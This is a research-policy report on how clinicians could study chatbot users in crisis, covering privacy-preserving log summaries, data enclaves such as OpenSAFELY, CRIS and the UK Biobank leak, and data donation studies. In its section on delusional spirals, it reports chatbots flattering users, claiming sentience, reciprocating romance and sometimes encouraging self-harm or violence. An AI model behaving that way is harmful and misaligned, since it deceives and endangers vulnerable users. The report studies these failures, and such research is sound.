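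According to Annamalai and colleagues, Microsoft's system for health conversations works more like Clio. It automatically removes identifiers, then summarizes and clusters the conversations. OpenAI removes identifiers, then sorts conversations with five classifiers that have up to 333 labels each, and publishes results only for groups of at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues expect that their attack could in principle work on these systems, but that it would have to be adapted. Google's system removes health information before analysis, which would rule out most clinical questions.

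Companies use these tools for their own studies. Anthropic believes its pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data, although OpenAI had earlier worked with researchers at MIT on a study of emotional use of ChatGPT. Hicke worked on the Copilot study as an intern at Microsoft Research. Because Microsoft cannot release the data, she and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat and published the code and labels from that analysis.

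### What summaries could tell clinicians

A tool like Clio could already answer a simpler version of the clinicians' question about how replies to suicidal users change and how those users fare. It could find conversations in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts, then record whether the chatbot mentioned a crisis line, urged the user to contact someone or agreed that the situation was hopeless. Comparing the results across model versions would show whether a new release handled these disclosures better than the last.

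Summaries could also show what sets off a crisis detector by mistake. Tamkin and colleagues grouped conversations that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged and found harmless clusters among them, including job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A similar analysis of conversations flagged by a suicide detector might turn up clusters of false alarms about novels, school essays or a friend's bereavement. Researchers could then improve the detector without reading anyone's chats. Finding the cases it misses would take a separate search of the unflagged conversations.

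Minimum cluster sizes limit how finely researchers can divide a rare group. The table shows the largest number of groups that different minimums would allow in the earlier example of 375 disclosures among 250,000 conversations, assuming each disclosure comes from a different user.

| Minimum size of a published group | Largest number of groups |
|---|---|
| 25 (Mehta's test) | 15 |
| 50 (the copy of Clio in the Cliopatra tests) | 7 |
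| 100 users (OpenAI) | 3 |
| More than 200 users (Microsoft) | 1 |

A bigger search would help, and the cost of computing would be a minor obstacle for a large chatbot. In 2024, Clio's first step cost about $45 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, a company could screen ten million conversations for less than $5,000 and find about 15,000 disclosures if the disclosure rate stayed the same. Clio would still be a poor way to find a rare course of illness that nobody has described. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it detects only patterns that many conversations share and cannot prove that something never happens.

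The order of events within a conversation is harder to study. The model reads the whole conversation in step 1, so researchers can ask whether the chatbot first urged the user to get help and later stopped. But they have to think of the question beforehand, and they get back a percentage, not the wording that changed. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine how single conversations developed. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster per facet, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several subjects. If someone asks for help with a cover letter and mentions an overdose near the end, the conversation may therefore be grouped only with job applications.

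The pilot could not follow people over time because each study used its own random sample of conversations. This was partly deliberate. Anthropic says separate samples make it hard to identify people by combining studies, and that it would reconsider its privacy assessment if it supported research that followed users over time. The Copilot study suggests a compromise in which the company links each user's conversations internally and publishes only averages for large groups. Clinicians could then learn what share of users who disclosed suicidal thoughts got weaker advice a month later, but not what happened to any individual.

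In a study of work, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to Claude usage inside its privacy-preserving system. To track how users fare, a company could do the same with a monthly depression questionnaire that users agreed to complete. This would give clinicians a measure of health that the logs lack, but it would miss people who stopped answering, including those who had died.

### Whether anyone can check the labels

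All these results depend on a language model labelling conversations correctly, and the researchers who use the labels cannot read the conversations. Shao and colleagues at Stanford checked the model's labels using public data. For each facet, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand, and the model's labels initially matched theirs 56% of the time. They then rewrote their questions until the model matched every label on those conversations. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same conversations were used to improve and test the questions. Even ten correct answers out of ten on fresh conversations would be consistent with an error rate of about 25%.

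WildChat is also a poor stand-in for ordinary use. Hicke and Tomlinson found that it contains far more heavy users than Copilot does. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The company's own researchers fix such problems by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. The outside teams could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. A clinical team refining its definition of "disclosure" would face the same restriction.

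Labels for emotions and for the chatbot's behaviour are the least certain. Tamkin and colleagues checked how well Clio identifies the subject of a conversation, and Anthropic warns against citing those figures to support labels for a user's emotional state. It also warns that the tool tends to interpret conversations negatively. If a question such as "How did the chatbot fail this user?" requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even when every reply was good. It may, for example, label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the chatbot expressed no doubt. Anthropic recommends including an option for "nothing notable" and advises against using the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. It suggests fixed categories for such estimates, because two runs on the same data can produce different clusters.

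Fixed categories have problems too. Hicke and Tomlinson asked two people to judge whether users had completed their tasks. The two agreed on 62% of the conversations, and the model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The samples had a larger share of difficult cases than normal traffic, and the researchers estimate that the model would match the two people on 72% and 81% of ordinary conversations. By reading WildChat conversations, they found that the model often chose "incomplete" when the user had no task and had only said "Hi". They then treated the label as a measure of how concrete the request was. If they had seen only cluster summaries, they would probably have reported that many tasks had failed.

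Clinicians could guard against this by testing their questions on transcripts that people in crisis have agreed to share. METR did something similar when it compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take with times recorded in an earlier study. But few such transcripts exist, and the people who share them may differ from those who don't. A direct check would require clinicians from outside the company to read and label a random sample of the real conversations without seeing the model's answers, then publish how often their labels matched the model's. For each facet, a few hundred conversations would be enough to estimate the model's error rate, if the sample included plenty of the rare cases.

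## Data enclaves, as used in health research

Clinicians who want to check a company's labels against real conversations need somewhere to read those conversations. Health researchers have a similar problem with medical records, and many now work in a data enclave, a controlled computing environment where approved researchers can analyse data but cannot copy it out. British health services usually call this a trusted research environment or a secure data environment. Health Data Research UK's *Trusted Research* (2020) describes a "decisive pivot" from sending data out to having researchers work on it remotely.

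### From application to publication

The details vary, but a project usually goes through six steps.

1. The researcher applies with a question, a list of the data needed and the expected public benefit. A committee, which may include patients, approves or rejects the project.
2. Staff check who the researcher is. The researcher takes a course on confidentiality, and the researcher's employer signs a contract that forbids misuse.
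3. Staff set up a workspace with only the data that the project needs, after removing names and similar details.
4. The researcher logs in remotely or from a supervised room. The software blocks copying and downloading, and the workspace usually has no open internet connection.
5. If the researcher wants to take out a table or a chart, staff first inspect it for anything that could reveal a person. This is output checking.
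6. The researcher publishes the results, and staff close the workspace but keep a log of what happened in it.

Many enclaves organise these controls around the Five Safes, a framework that grew out of work at Britain's Office for National Statistics in 2003. Its website, Five Safes, sets it out as questions: whether a use of the data is appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible (safe projects), whether the users can be trusted (safe people), what risk of disclosure lies in the data itself (safe data), what protection the workspace provides (safe settings), and what the results reveal (safe outputs).

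The five controls vary in strength, and a stronger one can make up for a weaker one. A file that anyone can download depends entirely on safe data. An enclave can hold riskier records because the other four controls provide more of the protection, so it suits transcripts that stay identifiable after cleaning.

Output checkers look for small counts, for extreme values (the most messages sent in a week describes one user), and for pairs of tables that reveal a person when one is subtracted from the other. OpenSAFELY, an English system for studying health records, has researchers delete counts of seven or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five. In the earlier example of 375 disclosures split into 40 subgroups, the average subgroup had about nine. If the counts vary around that average by chance, the rule would delete about 11 of the 40. That is a considerable loss, but smaller than the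 loss from person-level differential privacy, which made every subgroup unreadable. However, output checking gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy and depends on the checkers' judgement.

### OpenSAFELY: researchers send code and never see the records

A team at Oxford built OpenSAFELY in 2020 with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the companies that store general practitioners' records. The records stay in those companies' data centres. Researchers write their analysis program on their own computers, using dummy data with the same columns as the real data. They submit the program, and the system runs it on the real records and publishes the code, so outsiders can see which analyses researchers have run.

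The results go to a restricted server. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* explains that researchers first apply disclosure rules to their own tables, then request release of only what the project needs. Two trained checkers review each request, according to an earlier version of that guidance. The Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023) explains how the framework shaped this design.

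The first large study took only weeks and covered more than 17 million adults, including about 11,000 whose deaths were linked to COVID-19. It measured how the risk of death varied with age, ethnicity, deprivation and existing illness, without anyone on the research team needing to open a patient's record.

The method worked well partly because GP records store diagnoses as codes from a fixed list, so a program written on dummy data finds the same codes in the real data. Chat logs have no such codes, so a language model would have to label the conversations. Someone would then have to check its labels against the real text, as with the labels in a company's own summaries.

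### Sentinel: one question sent to many data holders

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses its Sentinel System to monitor the safety of medicines after approval. A 2007 law required the agency to build a system that could draw on the records of 100 million people. Insurers and health systems keep those records behind their own firewalls, in a common format, rather than in one place. A coordinating centre sends each of them the same program to run, then combines the results they send back, which are mostly summaries.

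This approach can produce answers quickly, but they can be misleading if they don't account for differences between patients. The FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010 and soon received many reports of serious bleeding. A quick query through Sentinel's pilot found that new users of dabigatran had fewer stomach and gut bleeds than new users of warfarin, the older drug. This suggested that doctors were more likely to report bleeding with a new drug. But the query did not fully adjust for differences between the two groups. In 2014, a larger FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for many of these differences, found more gut bleeding with dabigatran, though fewer strokes and deaths. A count comparing how two chatbots' users fare could mislead for the same reason.

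Sentinel's design suits a market with several chatbot companies because none of them would have to give its logs to a rival or a central archive. A clinical team could send each company the same program, such as the one described earlier that counts helpline mentions after a first disclosure. The companies would first have to agree on a common format for times, accounts, model versions and safety flags. They would also have to run the program honestly. Sentinel's partners work under contract to a regulator, but no chatbot company does so for this purpose.

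### CRIS: reading psychiatric notes under patient oversight

The closest precedent for reading chat logs is the Clinical Record Interactive Search, or CRIS. South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust serving about 1.3 million people in four London boroughs, created it in 2007 and 2008. Approved researchers can search and read de-identified psychiatric records, including the free-text notes clinicians write after seeing a patient. *Ascertaining social worker contacts in routine mental healthcare and describing their distribution* reports more than 500,000 records.

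Maudsley BRC (2024), the trust's research centre, explains that researchers can search for a diagnosis or any word or phrase in a note, and choose which fields to retrieve as a spreadsheet. They can search the whole archive or only entries from the last seven days. SLaM's *BRC Clinical Records Interactive Search (CRIS) Usage Regulations* restricts access to the trust's own network and allows researchers to save data only on a shared drive inside its firewall.

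To hide names, the trust's software compiles a list of identifiers from the fields where staff enter a patient's details, then replaces each match in the notes with "ZZZZZ". This works better than guessing which words are names, because the hospital already knows the patient's name. A chatbot company could do the same with an account holder's name and email address, but it has no list of the other people and places a user mentions, such as a sister, a manager or a school.

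According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text data for health research?*, a patient-led group developed the security model for CRIS. A patient-led committee reviews every application and reports to the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for the confidentiality of patients' information. The trust does not ask each patient for consent, but patients can opt out. A research ethics committee has approved CRIS as an anonymised data resource.

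Some CRIS findings depend on the wording of notes. In 2015, Rashmi Patel's team at King's College London used software to find descriptions of "negative" symptoms, such as loss of motivation and withdrawal, in the notes of 7,678 patients with schizophrenia. About 41% had two or more, and those patients were more likely to go into hospital. Clinicians rarely record these symptoms as codes, so a system without free text would have missed most of them. The trust has also linked CRIS to national hospital and death records, so researchers can find out what happened to patients afterwards, which chat logs alone do not show.

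CRIS differs from a chat-log enclave in two important ways. The trust already had a duty of care to these patients and a legal basis for holding their notes, whereas a chatbot company's users are not its patients. The notes are also professionals' summaries, while chat logs record conversations word for word.

### UK Biobank: what happens without output checks

UK Biobank holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download de-identified data, under a contract that required them to keep it secure and delete it when their project ended. It opened a cloud platform in 2021 and made it the default in 2024.

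The first failures involved data that researchers had already downloaded. Journals encourage researchers to publish their analysis code, and during 2025 some researchers accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' data along with it. UK Biobank responded with compulsory training and daily automated scans, and suspended a major US university because one of its researchers had been careless. In March 2026, *The Guardian* reported dozens of these exposures, including a file with hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes how a reporter, with one volunteer's agreement, found that person's diagnoses using only a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation. Rory Collins, the chief executive, told participants there was no evidence that anyone had been "unwillingly identified".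 That may be true, but someone who recognised a relative in the file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

The same month, the British privacy campaign group medConfidential pointed out a larger gap, describing UK Biobank in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) as claiming to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". On 14 April, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered consultancy or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' data, including one that advertised records on all 500,000.

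UK Biobank (2026) published its Oversight Committee's investigation in June. There was a control for each of the Five Safes, but the data still leaked.

| Dimension | UK Biobank's control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | A committee approved each project | Staff traced data from all three listings to approved projects |
| People | Staff vetted registered researchers | In two cases, an unregistered person used a colleague's account |
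| Data | Staff removed names, addresses and free text | A reporter still found a cooperating volunteer's records |
| Settings | The platform blocked downloads of the original files | Users modified the data and then exported it |
| Outputs | Staff reviewed researchers' publications | Nobody checked files as they left the platform |

The lack of a check on exports mattered most. Researchers need to take their results off the platform, so it let them download files they had created. Anyone who altered a table of participants could export it as a "result". The borrowed accounts made this easier, but a registered researcher could have done the same. UK Biobank had known of the gap. A 2025 notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, invited companies to build an "airlock" to check exports. Checking them by hand would have taken more than 80 full-time staff for the nearly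 5,000 people who used the platform each month, so UK Biobank had kept the platform open while it planned an automated system.

UK Biobank believes that nobody sold any data through these listings, but its investigators relied heavily on accounts from the hospitals involved, which they could not verify. Its monitoring had missed the listings, and it might never have known about them without the tip-off. An enclave's clean record is therefore limited evidence that its data is secure, because an approved user may be able to steal data without leaving a visible trace.

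UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, stopping analyses that were running, and has been slow to reopen it. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and funding milestones. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, promised a phased reopening from September, at first with no downloads, then with limited manual checks, and with automated checks by early 2027. In mid-November, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reported that an independent security firm had passed the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed their withdrawal.

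Old copies remain a problem because about 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted data after their contracts ended. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the most important change was blocking downloads of participants' data, because the old system relied on trust. Some chat data are already shared on the same kind of trust. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations, offers academics part of its collection under an agreement that forbids re-identification. The agreement also forbids redistribution, as UK Biobank's contract did.

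A chat-log enclave would hold riskier data than a health research enclave. UK Biobank treats free text in clinical notes as indirectly identifying and does not give it to researchers, and chat transcripts are almost entirely free text. The Oversight Committee also warned that an AI model trained on participants' data might later reproduce it. If a clinical team trains a suicide detector inside an enclave, the trained model is also an output, and a checker cannot inspect its millions of numbers by eye. It is safer to keep the model inside and release only its test results.

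### Secure hardware and OpenAI's clean room

UK Biobank's volunteers and Anthropic's outside teams both had to trust whoever ran the computers. Secure hardware, the sealed and encrypted part of a processor that Google uses for Recorder, can let outsiders verify some of what they would otherwise have to trust.

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program loaded into the sealed part. Changing any part of the program changes the fingerprint.
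2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The data holder compares the fingerprint with that of the program it approved. If they match, it sends the key that decrypts the data.

This exchange is called remote attestation. A chatbot company could use it to make sure that a university runs only the approved analysis on the company's logs. Clinicians could use it to confirm that a company ran their program unchanged, but they would not learn whether the company had left out embarrassing conversations before the program started. Remote attestation proves only which program is running, so someone still has to check that the program's results are harmless.

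The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025, several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could attach a cheap device to its memory and defeat protections made by Intel and AMD. One of the attacks extracted the signing keys, which would let an attacker fake the signature in step 2. A company that hosts its own secure hardware has this access, so it would be safer for another organization to host the machines. Secure hardware also cannot protect a transcript once it appears on a clinician's screen.

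OpenAI used a data clean room for part of its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. According to Harvard's D3, a digital technology institute, an outside vendor held the data for the analysis of users' jobs and demographics. The researchers could run only pre-approved queries and received only grouped results. They studied the messages separately, using the classifiers described earlier. United Nations University reports that the clean room applied the same minimum of 100 users per group and that no human read the messages.

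The clean room stopped OpenAI's researchers from linking a person's job to their conversations. A hospital could use a similar arrangement to study outcomes. The company would supply labels for conversations, the hospital would supply admissions and deaths, and a vendor would match them and return only totals. Neither side would see the other's records, but researchers could not tell from the totals whether the labels were right. OpenAI has already linked conversations to users' reports of how they were doing, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) says were collected through a pop-up survey and tied to a user identifier. For heavy users of voice mode, the researchers compared the survey answers with software-generated labels for the users' conversations.

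### Who would host and pay for a chat-log enclave

An enclave that lets clinicians read transcripts would look most like CRIS, but with the output check that UK Biobank lacks. Because no hospital holds the chatbot logs, someone has to choose a host for the enclave.

If the company hosts the enclave, there is no second copy of the logs, but the company could refuse applicants, watch what they search for and decide which results leave. A university or hospital would be more independent, but it would need another copy of the logs, which could be stolen or subpoenaed. As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep the full archive and send an independent host only the conversations that an approved study needs, for as long as it needs them. The host would then run the committee and the output checks. Companies already process sensitive health text for others. Akrivia Health, for example,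 prepares NHS mental health trusts' records for research.

Most of the cost is people's time. UK Biobank's estimate works out at one checker for about 60 researchers active each month, so 100 clinicians would need about two, and probably more because text takes longer to check than tables. Reading would take even more time. If a user has three conversations a week of 2,000 words each, twelve weeks come to 72,000 words, or nearly five hours of reading at 250 words a minute. For 375 users, that is about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of one clinician's working time, and a proper study would have two people read each history. Clinicians would therefore read a sample, test labeling software against it, and use the software to label the rest.

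Charities and public bodies fund UK Biobank. Its cloud provider donates credits for storage, and researchers pay for access. The FDA pays for Sentinel, partly with fees collected from drug companies. Sentinel's model would suit chatbots, because a fee based on the number of users would make the companies pay without letting any of them choose the projects. Until a law requires the fee, contributions would be voluntary, and a company could stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

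### Reading a transcript without recognising the writer

A clinician who reads enough transcripts may come across somebody she knows, and the likelihood depends mainly on where the transcripts come from. Suppose she knows 600 people and reads 375 transcripts. If the transcripts are drawn at random from 100 million users nationwide, the chance that she knows at least one writer is about 0.2%. If they are drawn from a region of 1.3 million people that includes all her acquaintances, it is about 16%. Logs usually include a rough location, so the company could exclude users near the clinician before removing the location. She should also stop reading and return the transcript if she suspects she knows the writer.

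Deliberate snooping needs a different control. CRIS's search by word or phrase helps researchers find a rare symptom, but a similar search of chat logs would let a jealous partner on the research team look for a user's conversations using a pet's name or a remembered argument. A staff member at the enclave could collect search terms from the whole team, run them and assign the results to researchers at random. The enclave would log every search and every transcript opened. It should also block access to the open internet and outside AI models, because the experiments on de-identified interviews relied heavily on web search and language models.

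Researchers' accounts need more protection than they had at UK Biobank, where a postgraduate borrowed a colleague's login. Having clinicians read transcripts in a supervised room, with an identity check at the door, would make that much harder. Researchers in Britain already use small secure rooms called SafePods for some sensitive government data. A supervised room also makes it harder to photograph the screen, which blocking downloads cannot prevent, but clinicians could still remember what they read.

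Material for publication is the hardest to check. Clinicians like to illustrate a finding with an excerpt, and rules against releasing small counts do not help an output checker decide whether a user's husband would recognise a paraphrase of their argument. The simplest rule would be to release only statistics and labels. If an article needs an example, the clinicians could invent an exchange and say so, or the company could ask the user for permission to quote.

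### Finding a person in danger

In a study of suicidal planning, every transcript describes someone who may be in danger, so a rule that clinicians report each case would mean reporting the entire sample. The law gives them little guidance. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Courts have tied that duty to the therapist-patient relationship, which a researcher does not have with a stranger whose old conversations she reads. Child abuse is an exception, because some US states require every adult who suspects it to report it.

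CRIS has an advantage when someone's notes raise alarm, because that person is or was the trust's patient and the trust has clinicians who can follow up. A chatbot user may have no one to follow up, and the enclave has removed the details that would identify them. Only the company can link a record's code to an account.

The enclave could include only conversations at least, say, six months old. By then, most immediate crises would have passed, for better or worse, and the company would have had time to apply its own safety procedures. But a child described in an old transcript may still be living with the abuser, so the enclave also needs a way to pass on a warning without revealing anyone's name to the researchers. A researcher would flag the record's code, and an on-call clinician at the enclave would decide whether the case met a threshold written in advance. If it did, the clinician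 would send the code to the company's crisis team, which could look up the account and offer help or contact the authorities.

An unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and users who hear that researchers may trigger one could stop confiding in the chatbot. The committee should therefore include people who have been suicidal, set the threshold for triggering a visit before the study starts, and tell users plainly what might happen.

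### Protection from subpoena

A court can demand the enclave's copy of a transcript, just as one ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. In the United States, the strongest protection for research is a Certificate of Confidentiality. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) automatically gives one to studies it funds, and other researchers on sensitive health subjects can apply. A certificate forbids researchers to disclose identifiable, sensitive information in any federal, state or local legal proceeding unless the person it concerns consents. Since a 2016 law strengthened the certificates, "identifiable" has included records that carry even a very small risk of being traced to someone, so de-identified transcripts would normally qualify.

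Courts have rarely tested the protection. In *People v. Newman* (1973), New York's highest court applied an earlier version of the law and let the director of a methadone programme withhold patients' photographs from a murder investigation. Boston College had no certificate for its recorded interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries, who had been promised confidentiality. Federal courts ordered it to give some of the recordings to the US authorities, who wanted them for a British murder investigation.

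A certificate would protect the enclave's copy and the clinicians' notes, because researchers compiled them for a study. It would probably not protect the original conversations on the company's servers, which the company collected for its own business. A lawyer could still seek a particular user's chats from the company. The certificate also does not bind foreign courts, so a British or German host would need protection under its own country's law.

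Certificates also complicate the plan for helping people in danger. The law allows disclosures that other laws require, such as reports of child abuse, and disclosures the person consents to. It has no general exception for a researcher who wants to warn someone about a suicidal user. If the company's crisis team counts as outside the research, sending it a record's code might breach the certificate. The study protocol could name that team as part of the research, or users could agree to such warnings beforehand, but lawyers would have to confirm that either works.

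The company could also destroy the key that connects record codes to accounts, so that nobody could trace a transcript by its code, even under a court order. But then the company could not contact a user in danger, and researchers could not add later hospital or death records to the study.

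## Transcripts given with consent, and what users say about sharing

Users can also export their own conversations and give them to researchers, who call this data donation. The company only has to provide an export button, and clinicians can read everything the donor shares. But researchers get conversations only from people who agree to take part, and some of the people clinicians most want to study are unable to consent.

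### From export to upload

A donation usually takes four steps.

1. The user asks for a copy of her data. In ChatGPT, she clicks "Export Data" in the settings, and OpenAI emails her a link to a folder that includes her conversations. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to this copy, and 300 people from the survey site Prolific used it for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026).
2. She decides what to leave out. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes a donation website, CANDOR, where she can choose which kinds of data and which dates to share. The site stores her choices with the file, so researchers can tell what she held back from what never existed.
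3. She reads what the researchers will do with the file and consents. Some studies ask for this before the export.
4. She uploads the file. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a program in the participant's own browser removed names and email addresses first, so the researchers never received them.

That program could not reliably recognise a workplace, a relative or a life event, so the researchers do not publish the conversations. The participants had agreed to research use but not to publication. Zaman and Garimella, who also worked with donated histories, could usually infer a user's country and gender after filtering.

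Users can sometimes take part in a study without sending researchers their conversations. For *GPTFootprint* (2025), a study of chatbots' environmental impact, participants ran a program on their exported chat file and reported only how many queries it counted. The program ran on Google's Colab service, so the file still went to Google's computers. A similar program could run on the user's own machine and count how often the chatbot mentioned a helpline after a disclosure. But researchers would not be able to check the program's labels against the text, and companies' own summaries have the same weakness.

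Paid panels are the quickest way to collect many histories. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations from 2,626 Americans whom a data company, Measure Protocol, had paid to share them. The conversations contain more than 1.1 million prompts, and about 41,500 of the conversations concern health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 1,252 donated histories from another panel to study what ChatGPT logs reveal about people's health. These panels are large for most research questions but small for studying crises, because at OpenAI's rate about four of Wang's 2,626 users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Researchers who want transcripts from people in crisis therefore have to look for those people directly.

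### Logs from people who reported delusions

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on messages from 19 people. Jared Moore's team collected them after he gave up on simulations. From September 2025 to January 2026, an online survey invited people to describe how a chatbot had harmed them and upload their logs. Other participants came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, which removed identifiers before passing logs on. Some logs came from family members. The team excluded non-English logs, files that were hard to parse and logs without signs of delusions.

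The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours by the user or the chatbot. A language model then labelled all 391,562 messages. When three people labelled each of 560 messages, the model matched the majority on 77.9% of them. Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. A cluster summary would not have revealed the 51 mistaken flags for violent thoughts. The researchers did not check the unflagged messages in the same way, so the model may have missed other cases.

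About 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and described the user or the user's ideas as having great significance in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's words may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to bring up romance.

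When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged it or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. These percentages are based on 69 messages, many of which could come from a few participants. The paper's chart shows the chatbot encouraging violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases, but the figure in the text is 17%. The text may have mixed up two rates, since the chart shows the chatbot discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases.

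Whole logs also show how a user's problems developed. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. But the logs came without diagnoses, only four participants gave their age and gender, and the researchers could not tell which model was used by nine of the participants. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

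Written accounts are easier to collect than transcripts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from users and people who knew them, 102 of which described delusions. Written accounts can cover people whose logs no longer exist, but they depend on memory and leave out what the chatbot actually wrote.

### Depression scores and teenagers' conversations

Donors can also answer health questions, which gives researchers some of the information that logs lack. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) collected histories from 766 Prolific participants in the US, the UK and Canada. Each participant also completed the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms in the past two weeks. Of these participants, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms.

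| | Score below 10 | Score of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| Conversations in which the user sought support | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Chatbot suggested professional help | 16.0% | 16.9% |

The third row covers all the health conversations and an equal number of others, and the last row covers only the health conversations. Participants with more symptoms asked for support about twice as often, but the chatbot suggested professional help to them only slightly more often. A language model assigned most of these labels, and nobody validated them clinically. The questionnaire covers only two weeks, while the histories go back much further, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse.

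Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict who would score 10 or more from people's language. Of the people their best program flagged, 34% did, compared with 25% of all participants. They concluded that such a method is too weak to justify screening people's private chats. This result is mildly reassuring about what an employer could learn from ordinary messages, though a stronger model might do better.

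Studies of teenagers are much smaller. For *YouthSafe* (2025), researchers guided teenagers individually through the export and let them choose what to share, collecting 344 conversations of about 12 turns each. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) used 253 logs from 11 people aged 13 to 21 who talked to characters on the companion service Character.AI. Researchers showed parents and experts excerpts rather than full logs, partly because some logs took 40 minutes to read. Letting teenagers choose what to share is right, but it probably leaves out the conversations that worry them most.

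### A trial and a study of ordinary use

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, one with paid volunteers and one with ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the full results of the volunteer trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants used a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open topics each day.

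After adjusting for time spent chatting, people with either voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. But people with the voices chatted longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4), so the adjusted comparison no longer relied on random assignment alone. People who chatted longer were lonelier at the end, but they chose how long to chat. Fang and colleagues also point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, which the holidays or the season could explain.

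*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* describes a study of ordinary use in which software applied 25 emotional labels to more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. The study also followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for up to three months. Most of them rarely or never had a conversation that triggered a given label, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most heavy users' rates stayed flat or fell, and a few users' rates rose. OpenAI knew too little about those few users' lives to tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as a bereavement, had caused the rise.

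| | Trial | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Can show | Effects of the voice or topic that chance assigned | How emotional use varies between people and changes over months |
| Cannot show | How people behave when nobody sets them a task, or effects of having no chatbot | Causes, or details of what people wrote |

In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most labels 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations did. In the trial, where people could not choose between voice and text, the researchers found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. People who want emotional conversation probably choose voice, so an analysis of ordinary use alone could have mistaken this preference for an effect of voice.

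A trial like this could not answer the clinicians' question about suicidal users. Its 981 participants would probably include only one or two with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. An ethics committee would also probably not let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expected to respond badly. OpenAI's researchers argue that platform users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. Their standard would rule out giving some users a different version without telling them.

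### What people say about sharing, and what they do

Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate imaginary uses of their conversations. Each person rated 30 short scenarios from 0 (strongly disagree that the use is appropriate) to 100. The scenarios varied at random in who received the chats, where, for what purpose and with what safeguards.

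In the baseline scenario, a US hospital receives all of a user's chats to improve people's experience with AI, after asking for consent, anonymising the chats and removing personal details. This scored 41, below the midpoint even with every safeguard on offer. The table shows how changing one feature affected the score.

| Change to the scenario | Change in score |
|---|---|
| User not told about the collection | −4.2 |
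| Personal details left in | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 |
| User told, but not asked | −0.4 (could be chance) |
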